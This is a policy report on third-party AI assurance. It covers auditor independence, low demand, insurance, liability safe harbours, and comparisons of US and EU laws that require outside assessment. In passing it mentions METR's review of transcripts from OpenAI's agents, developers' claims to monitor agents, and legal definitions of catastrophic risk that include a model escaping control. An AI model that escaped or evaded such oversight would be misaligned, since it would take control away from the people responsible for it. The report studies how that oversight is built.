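An assessor that helps a company design its safety controls should not then audit them. Desai notes that the assessor would be judging its own work and would have to admit its own mistakes. Splitting the two jobs between departments of one firm only partly solves the problem, because both departments still contribute to the firm's income.

A complete ban on advice would be too strict for a field with so few specialists. A reasonable rule would let an auditor explain a fault and recommend that the client fix it, but not design the repair or sell the client other services during the audit. For example, if the auditor tells a vendor that its model misses sepsis in too many elderly patients, someone else should retrain the model, and the auditor can then test it again.

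The accounting profession learned this lesson from Enron, an American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to Duflo and colleagues, the act restricted the other services auditors could sell to clients and created a body to decide who may do audits, investigate auditors and fine them. In the model's terms, these changes reduced *V* and raised *q* and *L*, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

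Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. Koivula and Tlaie want the same rotation for AI assessors and cite similar rules for companies listed in Britain. Rotation reduces the future income an assessor can expect from any one client. If the auditor in the example could earn only another $400,000 from the client, the expected gain from shading would fall to $240,000, which is less than the expected loss even if the chance of exposure is 5%.

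Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at one factory before the experiment, and its auditors still filed false reports. A lenient auditor could expect work from other factories when its time at one ran out. Rotation can also discard knowledge that is hard to acquire, since a team that has just learned how a frontier developer monitors its agents may be the most likely to notice a gap. Rotation is probably more useful alongside neutral assignment than as a replacement for it.

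#### Ties other than fees

Assessors can depend on a company without receiving a fee from it. Many of the people qualified to test frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and some still own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie list both as threats to independence. An assessor could keep anyone who owns shares in a developer off the team that reviews it.

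Friendship, marriage and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics still object to the ties some of its people have to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about dangers from AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

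These ties do not show that METR's findings were wrong, and its report on OpenAI's agents was unflattering. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well suited to evaluate models. A rule against every personal connection might exclude most people able to do the work. It would be better to disclose the closest ties and keep the people who have them out of the decisions those ties affect.

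### Protecting assessors who report bad news

An assessor who reports a dangerous fault may go unpaid, lose the contract or be sued over confidential information. These risks add to the loss of future work in the model, giving the assessor more reason to stay silent.

The contract can remove some of the client's leverage over the assessor. It can require payment in advance, so that the client cannot withhold the money if it dislikes the result. Credit rating agencies, for example, had to start charging in advance under a 2008 deal with New York's attorney general. The contract can also let the assessor say publicly that a client ended the work early, and tell a regulator about a serious danger despite any confidentiality clause.

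A company with more bargaining power than its assessor can refuse these contract terms. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want a protected channel through which assessors can report attempted interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. An individual auditor may also need protection from their own employer. If a junior auditor finds a fault and a partner removes it from the report to keep the client, a law that protects only the audit firm will not help the junior auditor.

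A California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their conduct, but would not require any company to have an audit. It would also protect whistleblowers in certain cases, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill's 2025 version. A draft from the California Legislature (2025) would require auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they follow good practice.

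Protection should not extend to careless or dishonest work. NTIA suggested in 2024 that a healthy practice of outside evaluation may depend partly on making auditors liable. Liability is hard to balance, because auditors will tend to exaggerate small faults if they can be sued only for missing one, and to leave things out if they can be sued only for a damaging report. A law could protect good-faith reports backed by evidence and still let people who relied on a false or careless report claim compensation.

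## Persuading organisations to seek assurance

Few organisations are looking for an assessor. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of participants at a March 2026 workshop in Glasgow, which Partnership on AI helped to run, named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Clients were least likely to ask for monitoring of systems already in use, although a hospital's sepsis model, for example, can get worse long after it is installed.

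CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) asked people in three British industries to pick the three most pressing barriers to assurance. Lack of demand was a high-priority barrier in recruitment and self-driving vehicles, and a medium-priority one in finance. Lack of knowledge and skills was a high-priority barrier in all three. Many recruitment firms bought their software from suppliers and did not know they might have to check it themselves. Yet participants across the study strongly believed that assurance gave companies a competitive edge.

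### Why organisations hold back

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) names regulation, liability and market expectations as the forces that make organisations seek outside assurance. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), which summarises the report, says none of these forces is strong enough yet. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and took part in the workshop behind the report. Many organisations don't know what could go wrong with their AI, or that outside assessors exist. Some developers fear exposing secrets, and some think their own testers are enough. Others are waiting for clearer rules. That can be sensible, since the US government was reviewing regulations that might hold back American companies, as Groves and colleagues noted in 2025.

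Even an organisation that understands assurance may have good reasons not to buy it. One is that others get much of the benefit. Suppose a thorough audit of a sepsis model costs $100,000 and would save each of ten hospitals $30,000. The audit is worth $300,000 in total, but no hospital would pay for it alone. The hospitals could split the bill if somebody organised them, but each would prefer to let the others pay. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes the same problem among frontier developers, where a company pays the full cost of its safety research but its competitors get much of the benefit.

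A bad result can also be used against the company that paid for it. If an audit finds a fault and the company is slow to fix it, an injured person's lawyer can use the report to show that the company knew. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private, probably for this reason. Trout reports a more extreme version in cyber insurance, where insurers sometimes provide lawyers after a break-in who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

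Customers also struggle to tell a strong assurance report from a weak one. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* says that buyers have no reliable way to know whether a system will perform as promised, and that vendors cannot credibly show that theirs is better. If a careful audit costs $80,000, a superficial one costs $10,000, and both let the vendor advertise an "independently audited" product, a vendor that chooses the careful audit spends an extra $70,000 on a difference its customers can't see. Customers could ask for more detail, but many do not know which questions matter.

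Low demand also keeps supply low. Firms are reluctant to train auditors without clients, and legislators in turn hesitate to require audits that few people can carry out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", though they were opposing a bill to regulate AI auditors and so had a reason to exaggerate.

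### The Glasgow poll

The workshop's organisers asked which policies would do most to raise demand. Of the 76 people who answered, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through public registers of how organisations use AI and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. Pratt suggests that participants may have understood these less well or thought them less effective.

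Legislation led transparency by about four people in the poll. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the order of the top two means little. The sample was also not random, because the participants had come to a summit on AI standards. Many were researchers, policymakers or assessors, and assessors gain clients when a law requires audits. The poll is reasonable evidence of what people in the field favour, but weak evidence of what would persuade a hospital or an employer to buy an audit. Asking organisations that considered an audit and decided against it would give better evidence of that.

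Registers and incident reports work indirectly. Wahl gives the OECD's monitor of AI incidents as an early example. A hospital that reads about a chatbot giving patients dangerous advice may decide to have its own chatbot tested. But it may instead conclude that its chatbot is different, and a short incident report is unlikely to show which test would have caught the fault.

### Public purchasing

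A government that requires outside assurance from its suppliers gives every bidder a reason to buy it. Bidders can then show the same evidence to private customers. According to Wahl, Partnership on AI's report recommends that governments first count assurance in a bidder's favour, then make it compulsory once the market is more mature.

Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the British government has planned to build a tool called AI Management Essentials into its purchasing. Organisations use the tool to assess themselves, so a supplier could complete it without hiring anyone from outside.

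Purchasing rules can also delay projects. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had written a standard for such purchases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he expected it to delay critical projects and raise their costs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Researchers at Imperial College London found that slow purchasing is already one of the things holding back demand for assurance in British defence.

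Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, doubts that purchasing officials should regulate digital technology at all, and concludes that they lack the best tools for it. An official who compares prices well may not know what AUROC to require of a sepsis model. A central team could write standard clauses for common products, but someone would still have to check that suppliers comply.

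### Customer contracts and investors

Private customers can set conditions too. According to Armilla's *Covering AI*, some large companies now require their AI suppliers to carry insurance against harms such as bias, copyright infringement and system failures, often for more than 10 million per claim. This requirement leads to assurance only if the insurer asks for it. Armilla sells such policies, so it benefits if other customers adopt the same requirement.

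A customer needs bargaining power to get such terms. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. A hospital that paid $60,000 in that period could recover at most $60,000, even if it owed its patients far more. Developers make an exception for some intellectual property claims. CSIS adds that even large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few to choose from.

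Investors can ask for an audit before they put money into a company, since a hidden fault could lower its value. According to techUK, investors now require assurance evidence. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that some recent lawsuits concern what companies told shareholders about their AI, which gives investors a growing legal reason to care as well.

But investors normally keep these checks private, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are. Investors also care mainly about harm that costs the company money, and the accusations against Delve suggest that they can be as easy to impress as anyone else.

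### Insurance

Insurers could reward assurance with lower premiums. Suppose half the vendors of hospital software are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim, while the other half have a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $20,000 (2% of $1 million) to cover the average risk, plus its own costs. Careful vendors may then find the policy too expensive and leave, in which case the insurer has to raise its price because its remaining customers are riskier.

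An audit that identified the careful vendors could cut their premiums to $10,000 plus costs. The discount would pay for the audit only if the audit cost less than $10,000 a year. A vendor facing possible claims of $10 million would save $100,000, so lower premiums will probably persuade companies with large risks first.

techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop, in which insurers' requirements also push companies to improve their checks. But Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", because insurers first need better ways to measure AI risk, and assessors are still developing them. It also points out that insurance mainly covers legal liability, which leaves out many kinds of harm.

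#### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and few have involved AI. The losses so far also vary enormously. CSIS lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a deepfake that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

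Insurers would need a lot of data to show that audited companies deserve a discount. If 2% of unaudited companies and 1% of audited ones make a claim each year, an insurer would need to track about 2,300 customers of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, many of the customers would be using different models. techUK explains that underwriters can instead simulate failures, or estimate the cost of a mistake from claims about similar human mistakes, such as a doctor's misdiagnosis.

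Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, because every new risk starts without a claims history, and testing an AI system to see how it fails is much cheaper than testing a nuclear power plant. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A US government report put it at once every 20,000 years, but the insurers' figure turned out to be about right. Trout works for AIUC but did this research before joining.

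Many customers may also suffer the same failure at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay about $10 million a year. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault harms patients at every hospital, the insurer could owe $1 billion. Auditing the shared model might reduce this risk, but auditing each hospital would not remove it.

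CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply some of the missing data. The proposal is modelled on a US aviation scheme in which pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from punishment. Companies might report small AI failures on similar terms, but CSIS expects some would disclose severe ones only if legally required to.

#### Who excludes AI and who covers it

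Many existing business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI risks by default. Insurers are now preparing to change this. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the standards body ISO), made available three exclusions for generative AI. These apply to different combinations of injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes claims such as defamation.

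More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their coverage, and by April the regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, including almost 28% from Liberty Mutual and AXA alone. But AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusions, and Insurance Journal reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would.

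W.R. Berkley has one of the broadest exclusions, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI. If a client sued a consultant over bad advice and claimed that a chatbot had written it, the insurer might refuse to pay even if the consultant had not used AI.

Other insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. These are the main examples in CSIS's report:

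| Insurer | What it covers | Check it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AI agents, up to $50 million per customer | Certification to AIUC-1, with quarterly tests |
| Munich Re | Models that fall below an agreed level of performance | Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool it insures |
| Beazley | Not specified | Answers to questions about how the customer manages AI |
| Armilla | Poor performance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | None reported |
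| CFC | AI risks, in seven types of policy | None reported |
| AXA XL | Some risks of a company's own generative models, but not of services such as ChatGPT | None reported |

Only AIUC clearly makes certification a condition of cover. A questionnaire costs less than an audit, but a careless company can answer it as confidently as a careful one. Many customers are also too small or too ordinary for these specialist policies. If their usual insurer excludes AI, an audit earns them no discount, and if it covers AI without asking about it, the policy gives them no reason to get one.

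Insurers similarly excluded cyber risks before offering specialist policies. In a study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections. At a panel described by techUK (2026), one speaker warned that outside assurance would probably become a box-ticking exercise without rigorous AI audit standards, which insurers might help to establish.

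### Reduced liability for assured systems

A government can also offer legal protection, known as a "safe harbour", to companies whose AI passes an outside check. This would give companies that fear lawsuits a strong reason to seek assurance without making it compulsory.

Fathom, a non-profit that also paid for CSIS's insurance report, has promoted this idea in several US states. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets safety goals, and private expert organisations write the detailed criteria and certify the companies that meet them. Fathom argues that experts can update their criteria faster than legislators can change a law. It sees protection from lawsuits as one possible incentive for companies to join.

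An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private certifiers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the defence would have protected the businesses that used the system as well as its developer.

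The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer for negligence. The certifier might lose its approval, but that would not compensate the family.

Such protection also gives a company less reason to fix faults it finds after certification. Suppose a developer discovers a fault that will cause $5 million of injuries and would cost $2 million to fix. If it expects to pay for the injuries, it saves $3 million by fixing the fault. But if its certificate protects it from paying, it saves $2 million by doing nothing, and the injured people bear the $5 million loss. A good certifier might withdraw the certificate, but only if it learned about the fault.

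Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that the bill would encourage developers to meet high standards that experts could keep up to date. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, replied that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards. A company with a sound certificate would therefore have some protection without a new law, and an injured person could still argue that the standard was too weak.

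In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection and limit it to developers. A certificate would create only a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken due care. The court would start from that assumption, but the injured person could present evidence to the contrary. This would still have helped developers, especially against people who could not afford an expert witness.

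The bill stalled that year, and Fathom planned a revised version for 2026 and similar bills in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Ohio's bill, still in committee in August 2026, offers more protection than California's amended version. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or certain kinds of deception.

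By January 2026, the official summary of California's bill no longer mentioned protection from lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade group, then complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law Newsom signed in September makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive, so an injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the fault even if the developer shows the court a good audit.

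## Comparing laws that call for outside assessment

A government that finds these incentives too weak can require companies to have an audit, as New York City did for hiring software. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require one from frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). In September California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Virginia ordered a study. A member of Congress has put forward two federal proposals. A 2024 EU law requires some AI systems to have an outside assessment before they go on sale.

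Earlier US laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the worst risks of their models and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two with the Illinois law and finds that neither requires an audit. Both require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but let each developer decide how much to use them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) places parts of the EU's law in the same group.

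If a developer publishes a claim that it monitors every AI agent its staff use, a disclosure law lets outsiders read the claim. An audit law sends someone in to check it. The laws and proposals that provide for such checks differ on most of the points that matter to an assessor:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
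|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Law; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028, register of auditors by 1 January 2029 | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | Bill text of 22 July 2026 | Law; main deadlines now December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Who needs an outside assessment | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Two tiers of developer, by revenue and AI spending | Makers of certain products and some biometric systems |
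| What the assessor judges | Whether the developer obeys the Act and its own framework | Depends on the audit | The same as in Illinois, and whether the developer controls its risks well enough | Lower tier: whether the developer follows its framework. Upper tier: also whether it controls its risks well enough | Whether the system and its maker meet the Act's requirements |
| Who picks the assessor | The developer | The client | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer; in the upper tier, among licensed IVOs | The maker, among bodies that governments have designated |
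| Guaranteed access | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | None | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems | Documents and data, and the model itself if necessary |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditor | Combined findings from many audits | A summary and a redacted report | A declaration by the maker, but no full report |
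| After a bad finding | The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing automatic | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the Act; court orders | The same, and emergency orders to stop a model | No certificate, so the maker cannot sell the system |

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those above a revenue threshold must be audited every year. The audited framework covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without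 human oversight, or escaping control. The law does not cover biased hiring software or a sepsis model that misses patients.

The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but it leaves most of the answers to the developer. A developer might promise to test each model for help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 80%. An auditor can check that the developer ran the tests and added any required safeguards, but if the danger begins at 50%, the developer can still pass the audit. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because the company sets its own pass mark.

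Illinois can also fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers some reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks counters this incentive, because customers and critics can compare companies' promises.

The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor with shares in the developer, but they do not clearly exclude one that hopes to be hired again next year. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of audit. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

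The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes or making copies. These limits protect secrets, but they would seriously hinder a team like METR's at OpenAI, which had about 1,300 long transcripts to examine.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and officials who ask to see the report get access under the Act "with redactions". The people who decide whether to sue may therefore not see the most important evidence, although the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

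A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing a model. The auditor explains the failures and recommends improvements, and the attorney general can ask a court for a fine. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of its yearly revenue. A developer that skipped its first audit would face the same maximum fine, which may be less than the cost of a thorough audit. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

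Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, among others, raised concerns. Before then, from January 2027, large developers have to register with the state and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

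### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California started by setting up a way to recognise assessors. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising an auditor as an IVO. The agency has to consider whether the auditor has skilled staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

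Each IVO will report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency will write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work, keep poor records or fail to protect clients' data. Since the law covers auditors of any AI system, a hospital could eventually use the state's list to find someone to test its sepsis model.

Under an earlier version of the law, a new commission would have published two sets of standards for assessing AI, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety, according to the California State Assembly. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. It focuses on who should be recognised as an assessor, so two recognised IVOs could still use different pass marks.

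AB 1405 has also become law, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official summary. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or perform a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A hospital's voluntary accuracy test would probably not count. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register, which would bar them from covered audits.

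The final law's independence rules are looser than those in an earlier draft, which banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study IVO licensing and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If the study goes to plan, legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the California bills.

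### How licensed IVOs would work

Both federal proposals come from Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the first with Representative Lori Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the first, is a discussion draft that also covers jobs, fraud and research. The second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers only frontier AI. Neither is law, and the July text leaves the bill's number and committee blank.

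Both rely on private assessors with a government licence. The process works roughly as follows:

1. An applicant gives the Commerce Department a plan that sets out its tests, its methods, and how it will keep them up to date.
2. The department grants a licence if it finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. A developer chooses a licensed IVO and gives it access to records, systems and staff.
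4. The IVO reports to the department at least every six months and recommends corrections.
5. The developer describes what it will do about them, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
6. The department can order another assessment to check the first, and must revoke the licence of an IVO that seriously fails in its duties.

The developer still picks and pays the IVO, so it can replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one. The power to order repeat assessments partly addresses this problem. In Gujarat, unannounced re-checks were one of the changes that made auditors more honest.

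The IVO's task is also harder than the Illinois auditor's because the IVO has to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, regardless of what the developer promised. Both texts define precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. The dividing line is 1 in 200. An IVO would have to estimate the chance without a record of past disasters, and weigh benefits that go largely to the developer and its customers against deaths among people who never used the model, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree about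 whether the model passes.

#### Who pays if the IVO is wrong

Both proposals protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove with clear and convincing evidence. The protection covers the assessor, unlike a safe harbour for developers.

Few firms would take the work without some protection from liability, because a single claim could be hundreds of times the firm's size. But the protection also removes much of what a careless IVO stands to lose, leaving its licence and reputation as the main reasons to be careful. A law could instead cap an IVO's liability at, say, a few years of its fees, so that victims of ordinary negligence could still recover something.

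### What changed between June and July

The June draft would have given large developers a year from enactment to hire a licensed IVO, whether or not any existed. If licensing had taken 18 months, every large developer would have been breaking the law for six months. In the July text, the year begins when the department first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client.

The July text also divides developers into two tiers, using totals over the previous 36 months:

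| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework, by an auditor without a licence |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The rules for the yearly audit closely resemble those in Illinois. Neither the Illinois law nor the June draft would cover a developer with $300 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years, but the July text would require it to have a yearly audit. None of the three would cover a research company that spent $3 billion and earned $20 million, although an unreleased model on its servers could be just as dangerous as a rival's.

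The July text is fairer to IVOs that report bad news. Under the June draft, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for an IVO that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The developer and the department also receive each report at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials have read it.

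The public would also learn more. The June draft did not make developers publish their reports, but the July text requires them to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Officials would get the full version and could challenge excessive redactions.

The biggest change is to what can happen when an IVO finds an emergency. The June version would have given the IVO seven days to refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to make the developer comply with the Act. The July version would give it 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and the developer could demand a hearing. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

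Neither text directly requires a developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends. The developer has to report its plans, and the IVO may call them inadequate, but only later regulations could oblige the developer to act. An emergency order is available only for an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill loosely defines as "present or impending". A developer with poor safeguards but no visible emergency could therefore receive critical reports for years without having to make the recommended corrections.

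Both proposals would override some state laws. The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but this ban and the draft's IVO scheme would both have expired after three years. The July text has no expiry date, and its ban is narrower. The ban covers new duties for developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk, so it would probably override Illinois's audit requirement. California's rules are more likely to survive because they bind auditors rather than developers. New York City's hiring law is also more likely to survive because it concerns the use of AI, which both texts largely leave to states and cities. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of its own, provided those rules include an outside audit.

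### The EU's mixture of self-assessment and outside checks

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale, its maker must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some makers can do this themselves. Others need a *notified body*, an assessor that a national government has designated for the purpose. The Act sorts them as follows:

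- **Products that already need an outside check.** Much medical software falls into this group. The notified body that examines the product also checks the AI requirements.
- **Biometric systems, such as facial recognition.** The maker can assess its own system if it has fully applied European standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- **Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring.** The maker assesses its own system.

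A vendor of hiring software needs no outside assessor in the EU, while an employer who uses the same software in New York City may need an independent bias audit. The EU's requirements cover far more than bias, but the vendor judges for itself whether it has met them. A sepsis model would normally go to a notified body, which can demand the training data and, if other evidence is not enough, access to the model. If the body refuses a certificate, the vendor cannot sell the model in the EU. None of the US laws and proposals makes a release depend on an assessor's approval in this way.

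The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. *Harmonised standards* are European standards that the European Commission requests and then officially lists. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate for it does not prove compliance with the Act.

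The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly for this reason. Under the amendments, the rules for listed uses move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A vendor that needs a notified body can look for one in NANDO, the Commission's public database, and should check that the body's designation covers its kind of system.

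#### General-purpose models

No notified body approves general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, could pose a "systemic risk". Its developer has to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to use outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find anyone qualified, which can happen because assessors are in short supply.

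The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the highest fine for a repeat violation in Illinois.

### Should a mandate wait for standards and assessors?

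Opponents of early mandates argue that requiring companies to buy audits does not create the expertise to carry them out. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might later have to pay for audits, but the difficulty is real. The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment, yet its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to construct.

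A poor audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. If a law gives every developer until January to produce a signed report, and only three firms know how to write a good one, developers who can't hire those firms will hire whoever is available. New firms will learn to produce reports that satisfy the law at the lowest price. Once hundreds of companies have paid for such reports, they and their auditors will resist a stricter standard.

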